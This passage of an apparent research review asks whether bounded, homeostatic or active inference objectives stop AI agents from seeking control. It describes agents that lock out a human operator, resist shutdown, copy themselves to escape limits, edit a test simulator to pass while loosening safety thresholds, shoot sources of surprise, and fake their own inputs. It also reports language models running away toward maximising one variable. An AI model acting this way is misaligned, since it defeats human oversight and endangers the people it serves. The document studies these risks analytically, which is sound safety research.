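An agent that tried to keep food and water perfectly balanced at every moment would also waste time running between them. Some needs are bounded on any one day but return the next, so the total effort has no limit. Many useful goals, such as earning money, have no natural set point. For these, Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns, under which each additional unit is worth less than the one before. An agent with these preferences still always prefers more, so it does not satisfy the second premise.

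### Learning agents that fail to stop

A trained agent may not learn moderate behaviour even if that behaviour scores best under its objective. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) tested this in nine small simulated worlds. In each, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares that may contain food, water, coins or danger. In the homeostatic worlds, it receives signals about how full it is and loses points for having too little or too much.

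He trained three standard reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and A2C), each with three neural network designs. Each agent trained from scratch for about a million steps, and he repeated this 100 times. He then tested each trained agent for 100 episodes of 400 steps. To limit costs, he gave the language model GPT-4o mini only one practice episode and one test episode in each world. It saw its rewards only during practice. For comparison, he included an agent that moved at random and one that followed hand-written rules.

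The table gives average scores when the layout changed between episodes. For DQN, it shows the best of the three network designs in each world.

| World | Random | DQN | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, with no upper limit | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Food, with a set range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Food and water, each with a set range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

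DQN did almost perfectly when more food was always better, but DQN, PPO and A2C all scored about as badly as random movement when they had to keep their food level within a range. A fixed layout helped a little, raising the best DQN score in the second world to −72.91. The hand-written rules did well, so the problem lay in what the algorithms learned.

These scores are weak evidence that the agents sought too much, because the homeostatic worlds penalise hunger as well as excess, and an average score doesn't distinguish an agent that overeats from one that starves. The scores do show that a bounded objective can be much harder to learn than an unbounded one. Averages can also hide rare failures. Pihlakas reports cases in which DQN agents did notably well in 95% of trials and failed badly in the other 5%.

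### Language models with two set points

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) removed the grid and asked language models to choose amounts directly. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four kinds of task, each with ten trials of 100 steps. The tasks were to hold one variable near a target despite random disturbances, hold two independent variables near their targets, harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it, and balance two goals with diminishing returns. At every step, the models saw the current state and a reward that correctly penalised excess where the task had a target.

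Both models largely succeeded with one target, but with two they often pushed one variable far beyond its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began adding 15, then 20, then 25 units to a variable that was already about 300 units too high. By step 99 it was adding 325 units at a time, and the variable finished 10,978 units above its target. In another trial, the model behaved sensibly for about 40 steps before an excess began to build up, and the variable finished 227 units too high.

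The balancing task produced a similar pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided ten units roughly equally between two goals, but from step 11 onwards it gave all ten to the first goal, and the final totals were 1,076 and 154. An explicit hint about balance improved performance considerably, though even then GPT-4o mini abandoned one goal in at least one trial. On the harvesting task, one model took too much and the other too little, but neither exhausted the resource.

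Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rates because they aimed to illustrate kinds of failure, not rank models. Some trials went well throughout. The examples show that runaway behaviour can happen, but not how often it does.

They offer several explanations. The models may copy their own recent actions, or their training may have taught them that more reward is always better. Training may also have added objectives together without diminishing returns. Finally, long repetition may shift the models' internal states towards erratic behaviour. Copying seems to explain much of the behaviour without assuming that the models want more. In the published examples with two targets, the models could add to a variable or leave it alone, and only random changes lowered it. A model stuck on "add 5" would therefore produce a runaway total, and one that stopped adding would have to wait a long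 time for the excess to disappear. Adding another 325 units was still a failure, but this setup makes the failures look more like greed than they may be.

*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, by Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, also describes the pattern more cautiously than the paper does. The paper says the models neglected one variable while maximising the other, but this account says they did so only sometimes. In the three published examples of runaway excess, GPT-4o mini kept the other variable within 12 units of its target, so it had not stopped following set points altogether.

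Language models also fail in other ways on long tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes tests in which they ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, with no clear connection to how full its working memory was. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also saw failures long before the models ran out of memory, but argue that the models in their tests failed in a particular way, by shifting towards maximising one thing.

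Both models tested in BioBlue date from 2024, and much stronger ones now exist, so the results may not hold for current systems. *Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a task closer to the greenhouse. Five language models track a changing target temperature for about six hours, choosing heater and fan settings every minute. In some runs they are also told to use the heater or the fan as little as possible. Adding a second target, such as humidity, would test whether the BioBlue failures occur in a realistic controller.

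### Where the bound comes from

Keramati and Gutkin's agent maximises reward but gains nothing from more food once it has enough. The active inference agent described earlier preferred more paperclips until its counter reached its limit. This difference comes from the shape of the objective, which a designer can choose in either framework.

Pihlakas's other proposals also rely on that shape. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs* recommends reward functions that level off or turn downwards, for reinforcement learning and for adjusting language models after their initial training. *Building AI safety benchmark environments* proposes applying a nonlinear function to each reward before the learning algorithm adds the rewards together. Control engineers have long used set points. Pihlakas says that workforce planning software he built with homeostatic objectives has worked for 15 years.

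A defender of active inference could still argue that the framework makes bounded objectives the natural choice. Pihlakas and Kuriakose make a similar point about control systems: the concept of "too much" is built into them, whereas reinforcement learning by default treats more reward as better. But neither set of tests included an active inference agent, so they provide no evidence that such an agent would learn moderation more reliably.

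On the second premise, homeostatic reinforcement learning has the stronger claim. Keramati and Gutkin's agent has no reason to act when nothing threatens its set point, because its reward contains no bonus for novelty. An active inference agent in the same position may still have something to learn, and learning it counts as a gain under its objective.

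## Instrumental control of the environment

The third premise of the safety argument is that an agent content with its preferred range lacks a maximiser's reason to seek control over its surroundings. This would follow if the surroundings never pushed the agent out of that range. An agent at its preferred temperature gains nothing from more warmth, but if people or the weather can make it colder, it may have to control them to stay within its range.

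### Finite goals and fortifications

Money and freedom of movement help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals have reason to want them. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that highly capable agents would therefore tend to seek resources and protect themselves. Even a finite goal can lead to this behaviour. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent turns the whole planet into computers to prove a single mathematical conjecture.

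The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, considered an agent with a finite target, such as making exactly one million paperclips. After making them, the agent still can't be completely certain that it counted correctly, and counting again makes success slightly more probable. If it cares only about that probability, it has no reason to stop counting, and it may keep acquiring equipment to count more reliably.

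Critics of Pihlakas's bounded objectives argue that making an agent lazy might not stop it from seeking control of its environment. An agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, and finds every thought and action slightly unpleasant, won't build a fortress around the bin for a tiny gain in certainty. But it could rent a server, copy its own program onto it and delete the part of the copy that makes it lazy. The copy would then work tirelessly on the fortress. Giving the agent other objectives doesn't obviously help either, because it can pursue them while the copy builds.

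Pihlakas accepts that this could happen, and he considers homeostatic objectives necessary but not sufficient for safety. But he argues that the helper would have a downside for the agent, because people would hold the agent responsible for what the helper did. He says a properly built helper would also share the agent's other objectives and expect diminishing returns from each extra metre of wall. He adds that someone who orders 100 paperclips usually plans to take them away, so the agent does not need to guard them for ever.

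His last point is the most useful, because a designer can act on it by describing a task that ends. The point about responsibility works only if the agent's objectives include staying out of trouble and somebody would find out. His description of a proper helper assumes that the agent wants to build one, but an agent that wanted only the paperclips would have no reason to.

Active inference preferences usually apply at every future step, so they resemble a goal of maintaining a state more than a goal of completing a task once. However, Bostrom's agent always benefits from more certainty of success, while an active inference agent may have a target for the probability of success. The greenhouse controller has such a target, and we can calculate what it would do about a person who interferes with it.

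### An operator and a lock

Suppose a human operator sometimes opens the greenhouse vents, perhaps to clear fumes after spraying. The controller's preferences cover only temperature, not fumes. When the operator has access to the vents, the greenhouse is within the preferred temperature range 80% of the time. The controller can lock the operator out without penalty, which raises this to 94%.

With the original preference of 0.95 for "in range", the risk per step is:

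Leave the door open: 0.8 ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) ≈ 0.140 nats.

Lock it: 0.94 ln(0.94/0.95) + 0.06 ln(0.06/0.05) ≈ 0.001 nats.

The difference is about 0.139 nats per step, or 13.9 nats over a plan of 100 steps. A controller that always takes the best policy will lock the door. Even one that draws its policy from a plain softmax will favour locking it by e^13.9 to 1, or about a million to one. The controller favours the lock because the operator can push the temperature out of range, not because it was given a desire for power or is hostile to the operator.

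The result depends on how well the greenhouse does with the operator present. The table compares the controller with a reward maximiser that has the same log preferences and whose only objective is to keep the greenhouse in range as often as possible.

| In range with operator | In range with lock | Risk (operator / lock) | Active inference controller | Reward maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 0.140 / 0.001 | Locks | Locks |
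| 95% | 94% | 0.000 / 0.001 | Doesn't lock | Doesn't lock |
| 95% | 99% | 0.000 / 0.025 | Doesn't lock | Locks |
| 99% | 94% | 0.025 / 0.001 | Locks | Doesn't lock |

The third row supports the premise. If the operator already allows 95%, the active inference controller has no incentive to use a lock that would raise this to 99%, but the reward maximiser does. In the first row, the active inference controller's incentive is a third of the reward maximiser's 0.412 nats per step, which is still enough for it to lock the door.

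The fourth row is a problem for the premise. An operator who keeps the greenhouse in range 99% of the time does better than the controller's preferences require, so the controller locks the operator out and gets more cold spells. An operator avoids this lockout only by keeping the greenhouse in range between 94% and about 96% of the time. Even with an operator at 95%, a controller that sampled its policy from the plain softmax would lock the door about 47% of the time over 100 steps, because locking and not locking score almost the same.

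All these figures assume that the controller can't predict when the operator will open the vents. If it learns the operator's timetable well enough to predict exactly which five steps in every hundred will be out of range, it stops tolerating them, as it did when it learned to forecast gusts of wind. Leaving the door open for 100 steps then has a risk of about 19.9 nats, while keeping it locked has a risk of only 0.1 nats if the 6% of failures behind the locked door remain unpredictable. The odds in favour of locking the door become hundreds of millions to one, even though the operator still leaves 95% of steps in range.

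### Theorems about power

The greenhouse is only one example, so it doesn't show how common such incentives are. Turner and colleagues address this question with theorems about Markov decision processes, a standard way to model a reward maximiser's world. Their model has finitely many states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities.

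They define the power of a state by how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

Here V(s) is the largest discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and γ is the discount factor. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the current reward, and the fraction turns the discounted total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

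The main results concern what optimal agents "tend" to do, which is defined by counting reward functions. Shuffling any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of reward functions. If one action leads to everything that another leads to, once the states are relabelled, and to more, then under some further conditions at least as many reward functions in the set favour the first action as favour the second.

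Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, whereas staying on lets it reach many states. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future, most ways of shuffling the reward values among states therefore make it optimal to avoid shutdown. This theorem also applies to bounded rewards, such as a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else.

The theorems apply only to optimal agents that observe everything. If the agent looks only one step ahead, having many options later gives it no advantage. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The theorems also give equal weight to every shuffled version of a reward function, whereas designers try to pick a good one.

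Later work relaxes the requirement that the agent be optimal. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a theorem that extends the power-seeking result to agents within a small margin of optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a much weaker condition called retargetability. Roughly, this means a designer can redirect the agent from one set of outcomes to a larger set by rearranging a parameter such as its utility function.

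Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple, and there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. A maximiser chooses death in the two assignments that give death the 10, and fruit in the other four. In general, suppose a designer can turn every parameter setting that favours the smaller set of outcomes into n settings that favour the larger set. If the new settings are all allowed and all different, at least n times as many settings favour the larger set. A rule that chooses death whatever its parameters is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

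Softmax choosers satisfy the condition. If a softmax gives death a higher probability than both fruits combined, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry gives the cherry that high probability instead. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes with a utility of at least 8 also satisfies it, provided that the threshold stays fixed when the utilities are swapped. With a threshold of 5, the satisficer picks at random between two outcomes, so death is never more likely than survival and is sometimes less likely. An agent that settles for any good enough outcome, as Friston and colleagues hoped agents with many preferences would, will still usually keep running if most of the acceptable outcomes require it to.

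### Do the theorems cover expected free energy?

The same test works for active inference if we treat the preference distribution as the parameter. Suppose a controller can, with certainty, switch itself off, keep running with the greenhouse in range, or keep running with it out of range. If its preferences apply to states and its sensors are perfect, the expected free energy of each state is −ln C, where C is the preference probability of that state, so the controller chooses the state with the highest C. With preferences of 0.90 for off, 0.07 for in range and 0.03 for out of range, it switches itself off. Swapping the 0.90 with either of the other figures makes it keep running. Four of the six ways to assign the three figures make it keep running, as in Pac-Man.

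This argument can still hold when outcomes are uncertain. Renaming the outcomes of a forecast does not change its entropy, so swapping preferences can still swap the risks. But the argument then works only if every policy that favours shutdown has a counterpart among those that avoid it, with the same probabilities attached to different states, and a real environment may lack this symmetry.

Ambiguity can break the argument because it depends on the sensors and so doesn't change when the designer rearranges the preferences. Suppose the sensors are so noisy while the controller runs that both running states have an ambiguity above 3.4 nats, while being switched off has none. The controller then switches itself off under all six assignments, much like the rule that always chooses death, because even the strongest preference for running can't outweigh the ambiguity.

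Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers active inference agents that minimise expected free energy only if their options have the right symmetry and ambiguity doesn't vary too much between those options. Even then, it gives a proportion of possible preference distributions, and engineers don't choose a distribution at random. An engineer could choose the distribution that gives "off" a probability of 0.90 and get a controller that accepts shutdown but does nothing else. Predicting what a particular controller will do still requires a calculation like the one for the lock.

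There is also an argument from within active inference that minimising expected free energy is itself instrumental convergence. The theory doesn't specify how far ahead an agent should plan. A natural choice is its whole lifetime, which might be endless for a machine. The total expected free energy of an endless future is infinite, so the agent can't rank plans by their totals. It can still reduce expected free energy step by step, by learning to predict further ahead and to carry out its plans more reliably. Agents with almost any goal would want these abilities.

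This argument correctly treats control as one way to lower expected free energy, but it goes too far in equating the two. When an unpredictable operator keeps the greenhouse in range 95% of the time, the controller's risk is zero at every step, so its total risk is zero even over an endless future, and more control would not lower it. An agent like EcoNet's thermostat, which looks only six steps ahead, has no endless total to reduce. The argument is most convincing for an agent that plans far ahead and has preferences the world seldom satisfies.

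Some defenders of active inference add that an active inference agent works to remain the kind of agent it is. The greenhouse controller has no preference about its own existence, but it may still act to avoid being switched off. If the heater stops when the controller does, the greenhouse will be outside the preferred temperature range more often, so a controller that forecasts that period has a reason to stay on.

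### Objectives that score only outcomes

The controller's preferences omitted the operator's fumes, which the designer arguably should have included. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines how much a designer would have to include. The agent in the paper has a perfect model of its environment and maximises the expected value of a proxy reward, which stands in for what the designer wants. The paper calls this objective consequentialist because it scores only outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about.

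Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy reward is higher when there are fewer power cuts and when the software passes tests in a simulator. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so there are fewer cuts, and edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Both changes raise the score and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. An agent that knew nothing would be harmless here, since it could hardly get a software change accepted.

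Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold has to be higher than what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing a reward unrelated to the designer's wishes, and no higher than what the best uninformed behaviour would achieve. To stay above it, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/a) × D(threshold ‖ baseline).

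The number a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. The baseline is the average true reward from pursuing an unrelated goal, plus half its standard deviation. D is the divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the threshold and the baseline.

For example, a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01 give a divergence of about 2.3 bits. If no outcome is attainable with a probability above one in a billion, the designer must convey at least 2.3 billion bits. A person choosing between two outcomes conveys at most one bit, so this would take at least 2.3 billion choices. The number is so large because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible, and must identify more than one safe outcome so that the agent has alternatives when one is out of reach.

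The theorem rests on strong assumptions. Its first version treats the true value of each outcome as independent of the others, so learning that frost kills tomatoes would teach the agent nothing about frost and cucumbers. A second version groups outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalisation inside a cluster and none between clusters. Marklund and colleagues doubt that values ever generalise exactly this way. If human values generalise broadly, the true requirement could be much smaller.

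Prior preferences don't obviously prevent the theorem from applying. It assumes that the proxy has a highest-ranked outcome, a second-highest and so on. Any preference distribution over a countable set meets this condition if it gives every outcome a nonzero probability, since the probabilities must sum to 1. The theorem then applies to an active inference agent whose score reduces to −ln C, as it does when the agent can predict each policy's outcome exactly. It doesn't directly apply when the entropy of the forecast affects the agent's choice, because the agent is then not maximising an expected reward.

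Marklund and colleagues attribute safety to limited capability instead. Another of their theorems concerns an agent that weighs the proxy reward against how far its behaviour departs from a harmless baseline. If the baseline policies sometimes differ in value, some proxy and some degree of optimisation do better than the baseline, however little information the designer can convey. Optimising beyond that degree can make outcomes worse. Designers can limit optimisation as easily in a reward maximiser as in an active inference agent.

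### Surprise minimisers that took control

Two reinforcement learning experiments show what agents learn to do when their only reward is for making the world less surprising, with no reward for power or for any particular task.

In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents with the log probability of each state under a model of the states seen so far in the same episode. One test world was a small version of Tetris, with a board 4 squares wide and 10 high. Falling pieces fill the board unless the player clears rows by completing them. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played without losing, matching an agent trained directly on the penalty for losing. It learned to keep the board low and orderly because such a board was more predictable than a growing heap.

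The table shows the estimated entropy of the states that different players visited. The second and third worlds come from the shooting game Doom. Their states are continuous, so the entropy can be negative.

| World | Random player | Novelty seeker | Surprise minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 17.1 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| Doom: dodging fireballs | −5.9 | −4.7 | −13.2 |
| Doom: defending a line | 19.9 | 19.6 | −23.4 |
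| River Raid (Atari) | 269.1 | 264.4 | 274.9 |

The surprise minimiser greatly reduced the disorder in the first three worlds, where a lot happens even if the player does nothing, but not in River Raid. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do poorly in most Atari games, where less happens unless the player acts.

The agents also learned to end episodes early. In Doom they did so as soon as possible, because a new episode returned them to a familiar starting point. In Tetris they stacked the pieces into one tower to lose quickly. Berseth and colleagues prevented this by making the player invulnerable in Doom and by continuing the episode after a lost game of Tetris. Ending their own episodes does not show that the agents are safe, because they did it to reach a predictable restart. They would presumably resist a shutdown that they expected to be followed by something unfamiliar.

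The agents had no fixed preferences, because their model kept changing with what they saw. In one variation, Berseth and colleagues initialised the model with a board pattern of their choice, such as a checkerboard, and the agent arranged the pieces to match it more closely. This is close to giving an agent a prior preference, although later observations can weaken that preference.

In *Information is Power*, Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave their agents only a partial view of the world, so the agents could hide from surprising events. In their largest grid world, the agent sees a 5-by-5 area of a 15-by-15 space with two rooms, one empty and one containing five moving particles. The agent can "tag" a particle in view, which permanently stops it. An agent that minimised the surprise of its observations, as in SMiRL, often hid in the empty room, like the occupant of the dark room.

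The main new method rewarded the agent for keeping its current belief about the world close to its average belief over the episode:

reward = −D(current belief ‖ average belief).

This objective has the same form as the risk term in expected free energy, but uses the agent's own history in place of the designer's preferences. When the agent can't see a moving particle, its beliefs about the particle spread out, so hiding no longer helps. The agent searched for the particles and stopped them. In a three-dimensional room it froze a bouncing box, and in Doom it turned round and shot approaching monsters. Rhinehart and colleagues evaluated each method on 150 episodes, 50 from each of three training runs, and report nearly expert performance in several of the worlds.

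A third kind of agent was rewarded only for gaining information about hidden states. It found the moving objects and watched them, but mostly left them alone. An agent rewarded for both information and familiar beliefs did control the objects. In the three-dimensional room, it tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, possibly because a box that still moved a little kept providing information.

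Rhinehart and colleagues warn that, without safeguards, an agent like theirs might learn to trap or destroy living things, unless it expected cooperation to leave it with less uncertainty. They add that several such robots in one place would probably learn to disable one another.

These results count against Wen's claim that minimising surprise makes an agent naturally averse to risk in a reassuring sense. In Doom, the agents avoided surprise by shooting its source. But the experiments don't settle the third premise. The researchers provided the means of control, such as the tag and the gun, so the agents didn't have to invent them. None of the agents had the kind of fixed preferences the safety argument relies on, so the experiments also can't show how a preference for 95% would have changed their behaviour.

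### Weakening the incentive

A defender of the third premise can reply that a sensible designer would not build the controller that locks the door. The designer could, for example, give the controller a short planning horizon. If the lock took seven steps to install, a controller that planned six steps ahead would ignore it. A short horizon also makes a controller that draws its policy from the plain softmax less likely to lock the door. It would choose an instant, free lock with probability 0.53 when planning one step ahead and 0.80 when planning ten. But a controller that always takes the best policy would choose that lock even when planning one step ahead. And a controller that can't plan far enough ahead to install a lock may also be unable to prepare for a frost.

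The designer could penalise locking the door. A single penalty of 5 nats outweighs the benefit of the lock for plans of up to 36 steps, but in longer plans the benefit exceeds the penalty. A penalty for every step the door stays locked works better. If the designer adds a preference of 0.999 for an open door, the penalty is about 6.9 nats per locked step, far more than the 0.139 nats that the controller gains.

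That would protect the operator from the lock, but the controller might have other methods. It could jam the vents or raise a false fire alarm whenever the operator arrived. If it could build a helper, a penalty on its own actions might not cover the helper's, as in the paperclip example. The designer would have to anticipate each method or find a penalty that covered all of them. Restricting the controller to actions that people take in similar situations would rule out many methods in advance. This limit on actions would work just as well for a reward maximiser.

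Looser preferences reduce the incentive to lock the door. Suppose the greenhouse is in range for 80% of steps when the door is left open to the operator and 94% when it is locked. The controller no longer favours locking once its preference for "in range" falls below about 0.88. At a preference of 0.80, leaving the door open has a risk of zero and locking it has a risk of 0.079 nats. However, this controller prefers the greenhouse to be out of range for 20% of steps rather than 6%, which is a poor outcome for the plants.

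The looser preference also protects the operator only if they behave roughly as the designer expected. Suppose the operator has to spray more often in summer, and the greenhouse is in range only 60% of the time. With a preference of 0.80, leaving the door open now has a risk of 0.105 nats. Locking it still has a risk of 0.079, so the controller locks the operator out when they most need to get in.

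## Information gain as a possibly open-ended drive

If an operator already keeps the greenhouse in range 95% of the time, the controller gains nothing from locking the door, because no change in temperature would improve its score. But expected free energy also rewards information, so the controller may still have a reason to seek information when the temperature is ideal. The fourth premise of the safety argument is that curiosity does not restore the reasons for control that a satisfied preference removes. Whether this holds depends on how much there is to learn and what the agent would give up to learn it.

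### States, parameters and structure

The controller may not know whether the greenhouse is currently in range. This is uncertainty about a hidden state, which the usual epistemic value covers. The controller may also not know how often a new extractor fan will start when signalled. The fan's success rate is a parameter of the generative model, and the novelty terms cover uncertainty about it. The plants may also have a fungus that the model leaves out, in which case the model has the wrong structure.

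An agent can keep gaining information about a hidden state indefinitely if the state keeps changing unpredictably. Heating keeps the greenhouse in range with probability 0.9, so each reading from a perfect sensor provides an expected 0.325 nats of information, and this amount doesn't decline over time. With a fixed parameter, each observation leaves less to learn.

### Learning about one fan

Suppose the controller starts with a uniform prior over the fan's success rate, treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Before the first test, it gives the fan an even chance of starting, a forecast with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Even if the controller knew the true success rate, it would still be uncertain about the test result, by exactly 0.5 nats when averaged over all possible rates. The expected information gain about the success rate from the first test is therefore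 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats.

After n tests, the next one should yield about 1/(2n) nats of information. The total is roughly half the logarithm of n, minus a constant. The table's middle column assumes the fan started in half the tests so far.

| Tests so far | Value of the next test (nats) | Expected total learned (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.0049 | 1.90 |
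| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 3.04 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000005 | 6.49 |

The total information gain has no ceiling, because the controller could always learn the success rate to another decimal place. But it grows slowly, by about 1.15 nats for every tenfold increase in the number of tests. If the controller considered only whole percentages, it would have 101 possibilities and could never learn more than ln 101, or about 4.6 nats.

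### When there is always more to learn

Now suppose a mechanic replaces the fan after every 100 tests, and each new fan has an unrelated success rate. The controller learns 1.90 nats about each fan, so its total information gain grows in proportion to time. After 10,000 tests it has gained 190 nats, compared with about 4.2 from testing a single fan 10,000 times.

An agent can also keep gaining information in a world that doesn't change if it keeps adding parts to its model. If it begins to model one more machine every 100 steps, it has a new success rate to learn each time. The structure learning that Da Costa and colleagues propose would let an agent extend its model like this, and there would be a great deal to add about people and their institutions.

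The agent could also create the change itself. Expected free energy includes the information a policy should yield but doesn't subtract the knowledge the policy makes obsolete. A curious controller might therefore knock the fan out of adjustment to relearn its success rate, much as Chen's robot dirtied laundry to wash it. A designer could prevent this by penalising the agent for any uncertainty it creates.

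### Noise

An agent cannot learn anything about its model from pure noise. If the controller already knows that the fan starts exactly half the time, the outcome of the next test still has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Knowing the success rate removes none of that uncertainty, so the information gain is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0.

An agent that sought only unpredictable observations would keep testing. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) distinguishes agents that seek entropy from agents that seek information. Noise distracts entropy-seeking agents from working out what sort of environment they are in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the two objectives coincide when the agent considers only deterministic environments, because anything it fails to predict there must be something it doesn't yet know.

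Active inference has an exception that depends on how the designer writes the model. If the model treats "fan running" as a hidden state that a sensor reveals, each test of the half-reliable fan yields 0.693 nats about that state, no matter how often the agent repeats it. Random events in the world therefore have epistemic value, although sensor errors still have none. This is why idling has the higher epistemic value in the greenhouse.

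### Where the curiosity term comes from

Proponents often present curiosity as a consequence of minimising free energy. An agent that minimises free energy now, they argue, must plan to minimise it in the future as well, and expected free energy is the quantity it should use. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* disputes the last step. It takes the variational free energy, conditions it on a policy and averages it over future observations. The result is the "free energy of the future":

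FEF(π) = E[ln q(s|o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)],

where p̃ is a version of the agent's model biased towards preferred outcomes. The first term contains the belief the agent would hold after the observation, whereas expected free energy has the belief before it. This changes the sign of the information gain. When the paper splits the new quantity into two parts, one measures how well states predict preferred observations, and the other adds information gain as a cost. An agent that minimised it would explore as little as possible.

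This is less strange than it sounds, because ordinary variational free energy also penalises a belief for moving away from the prior. The paper also shows that the free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprise under the preferences, so minimising it limits how large that surprise can be. Expected free energy normally lies below expected surprise, and an agent can reduce it by gaining information without reducing its surprise. The paper obtains expected free energy by subtracting information gain from the free energy of the future, and concludes that the curiosity term is "present by construction".

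The supposed penalty on information depends on how the designer builds p̃. The greenhouse preferences apply to readings. If the controller combines them with its own exact belief about the state given each reading, the information terms cancel. The free energy of the future then reduces to the expected surprise, so the controller would be indifferent to information rather than averse to it, and would behave like the reward maximiser with the same log preferences.

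*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* finds a related gap in the standard theory by comparing two definitions of expected free energy. The first adds ambiguity to the risk over observations, as in the greenhouse calculations. It gives the form with information gain exactly and the other common forms as upper bounds, but this definition has no rigorous justification so far. The second measures risk over hidden states. Its justification starts by assuming that the agent aims to reach its preferred distribution of states, but it doesn't yield the form with information gain. Instead, it rewards the agent for keeping many states reachable.

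The two definitions agree if the sensors are perfect, but with imperfect sensors, a preference over observations may not correspond to any possible preference over states. In the paper's example, a sensor is right 60% of the time and the agent prefers one of two readings with probability 0.8. The matching preferences over states would have to be 2 and −1, which aren't probabilities. The greenhouse controller would have the same problem if its sensor were right 90% of the time. Even a greenhouse that was always in range would produce only 90% "in range" readings, so the controller would have to change the sensor to reach 95%.

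### How the formula affects the choice of sensor

The choice between these formulas matters for safety because it affects whether an agent chooses accurate sensors. Suppose the controller runs its heater, which keeps the greenhouse in range 90% of the time, and can choose among three sensors. One is perfect, another is wrong 5% of the time, and the third is stuck on "in range". The table gives the score for one step, where lower is better. The preference for "in range" is 0.95 throughout.

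| Score | Perfect | Wrong 5% of the time | Stuck on "in range" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations + ambiguity | 0.021 | 0.257 | 0.051 |
| Risk over states + ambiguity | 0.021 | 0.219 | 0.021 |
| Free energy of the future | 0.346 | 0.464 | 0.051 |
| Risk over observations only | 0.021 | 0.059 | 0.051 |

With the usual score (first row), the controller chooses the perfect sensor because of the information it provides. The score based on states can't distinguish the perfect sensor from the stuck one, because a stuck sensor is completely predictable and so has no ambiguity. The stuck sensor also scores better than one that is usually right. A controller that planned several steps ahead might still value good readings because they would improve its later decisions, but the score for a single step doesn't include that benefit.

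The free energy of the future strongly favours the stuck sensor, since a constant "in range" reading is nearly what the controller prefers to see. The last row shows the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the one it desires, which *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* recommends as an alternative. This score keeps the information gain but drops the ambiguity penalty. When the greenhouse was certain to be in range, the controller chose a perfect sensor over one with 5% errors only because of that penalty, so under this score it would choose the sensor with errors.

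*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) suggests using the free energy of the future where safety is critical and unexpected behaviour is unwelcome, and expected free energy in fields such as research or entertainment, where exploration is useful or mistakes matter less. The paper proposes these scores for a separate gatekeeper that checks an agent's plans against preferences hidden from the agent, which makes them harder to exploit. But removing curiosity from an agent that acts on its own score also removes a reason not to deceive itself.

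### A device that fakes the inputs

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau examine this kind of self-deception in idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device that lets it replace its observations with any others it chooses. They support their conclusions mostly with informal arguments rather than full proofs.

A reward-seeking agent programs the box to show it the maximum reward. It will do so by the time it believes the box exists with a probability above 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it could expect without the box. If r is 0.5, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent with a fixed goal uses the box if faking the required observations is quicker than achieving them. An agent that seeks correct predictions in effect builds its own dark room by making the box produce a simple, predictable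 sequence.

The fourth agent seeks knowledge, which Ring and Orseau define as ruling out as many candidate environments as possible. Observations faked by the box can't rule out any candidates for the environment behind it, so an ideal version of this agent has no lasting use for the box.

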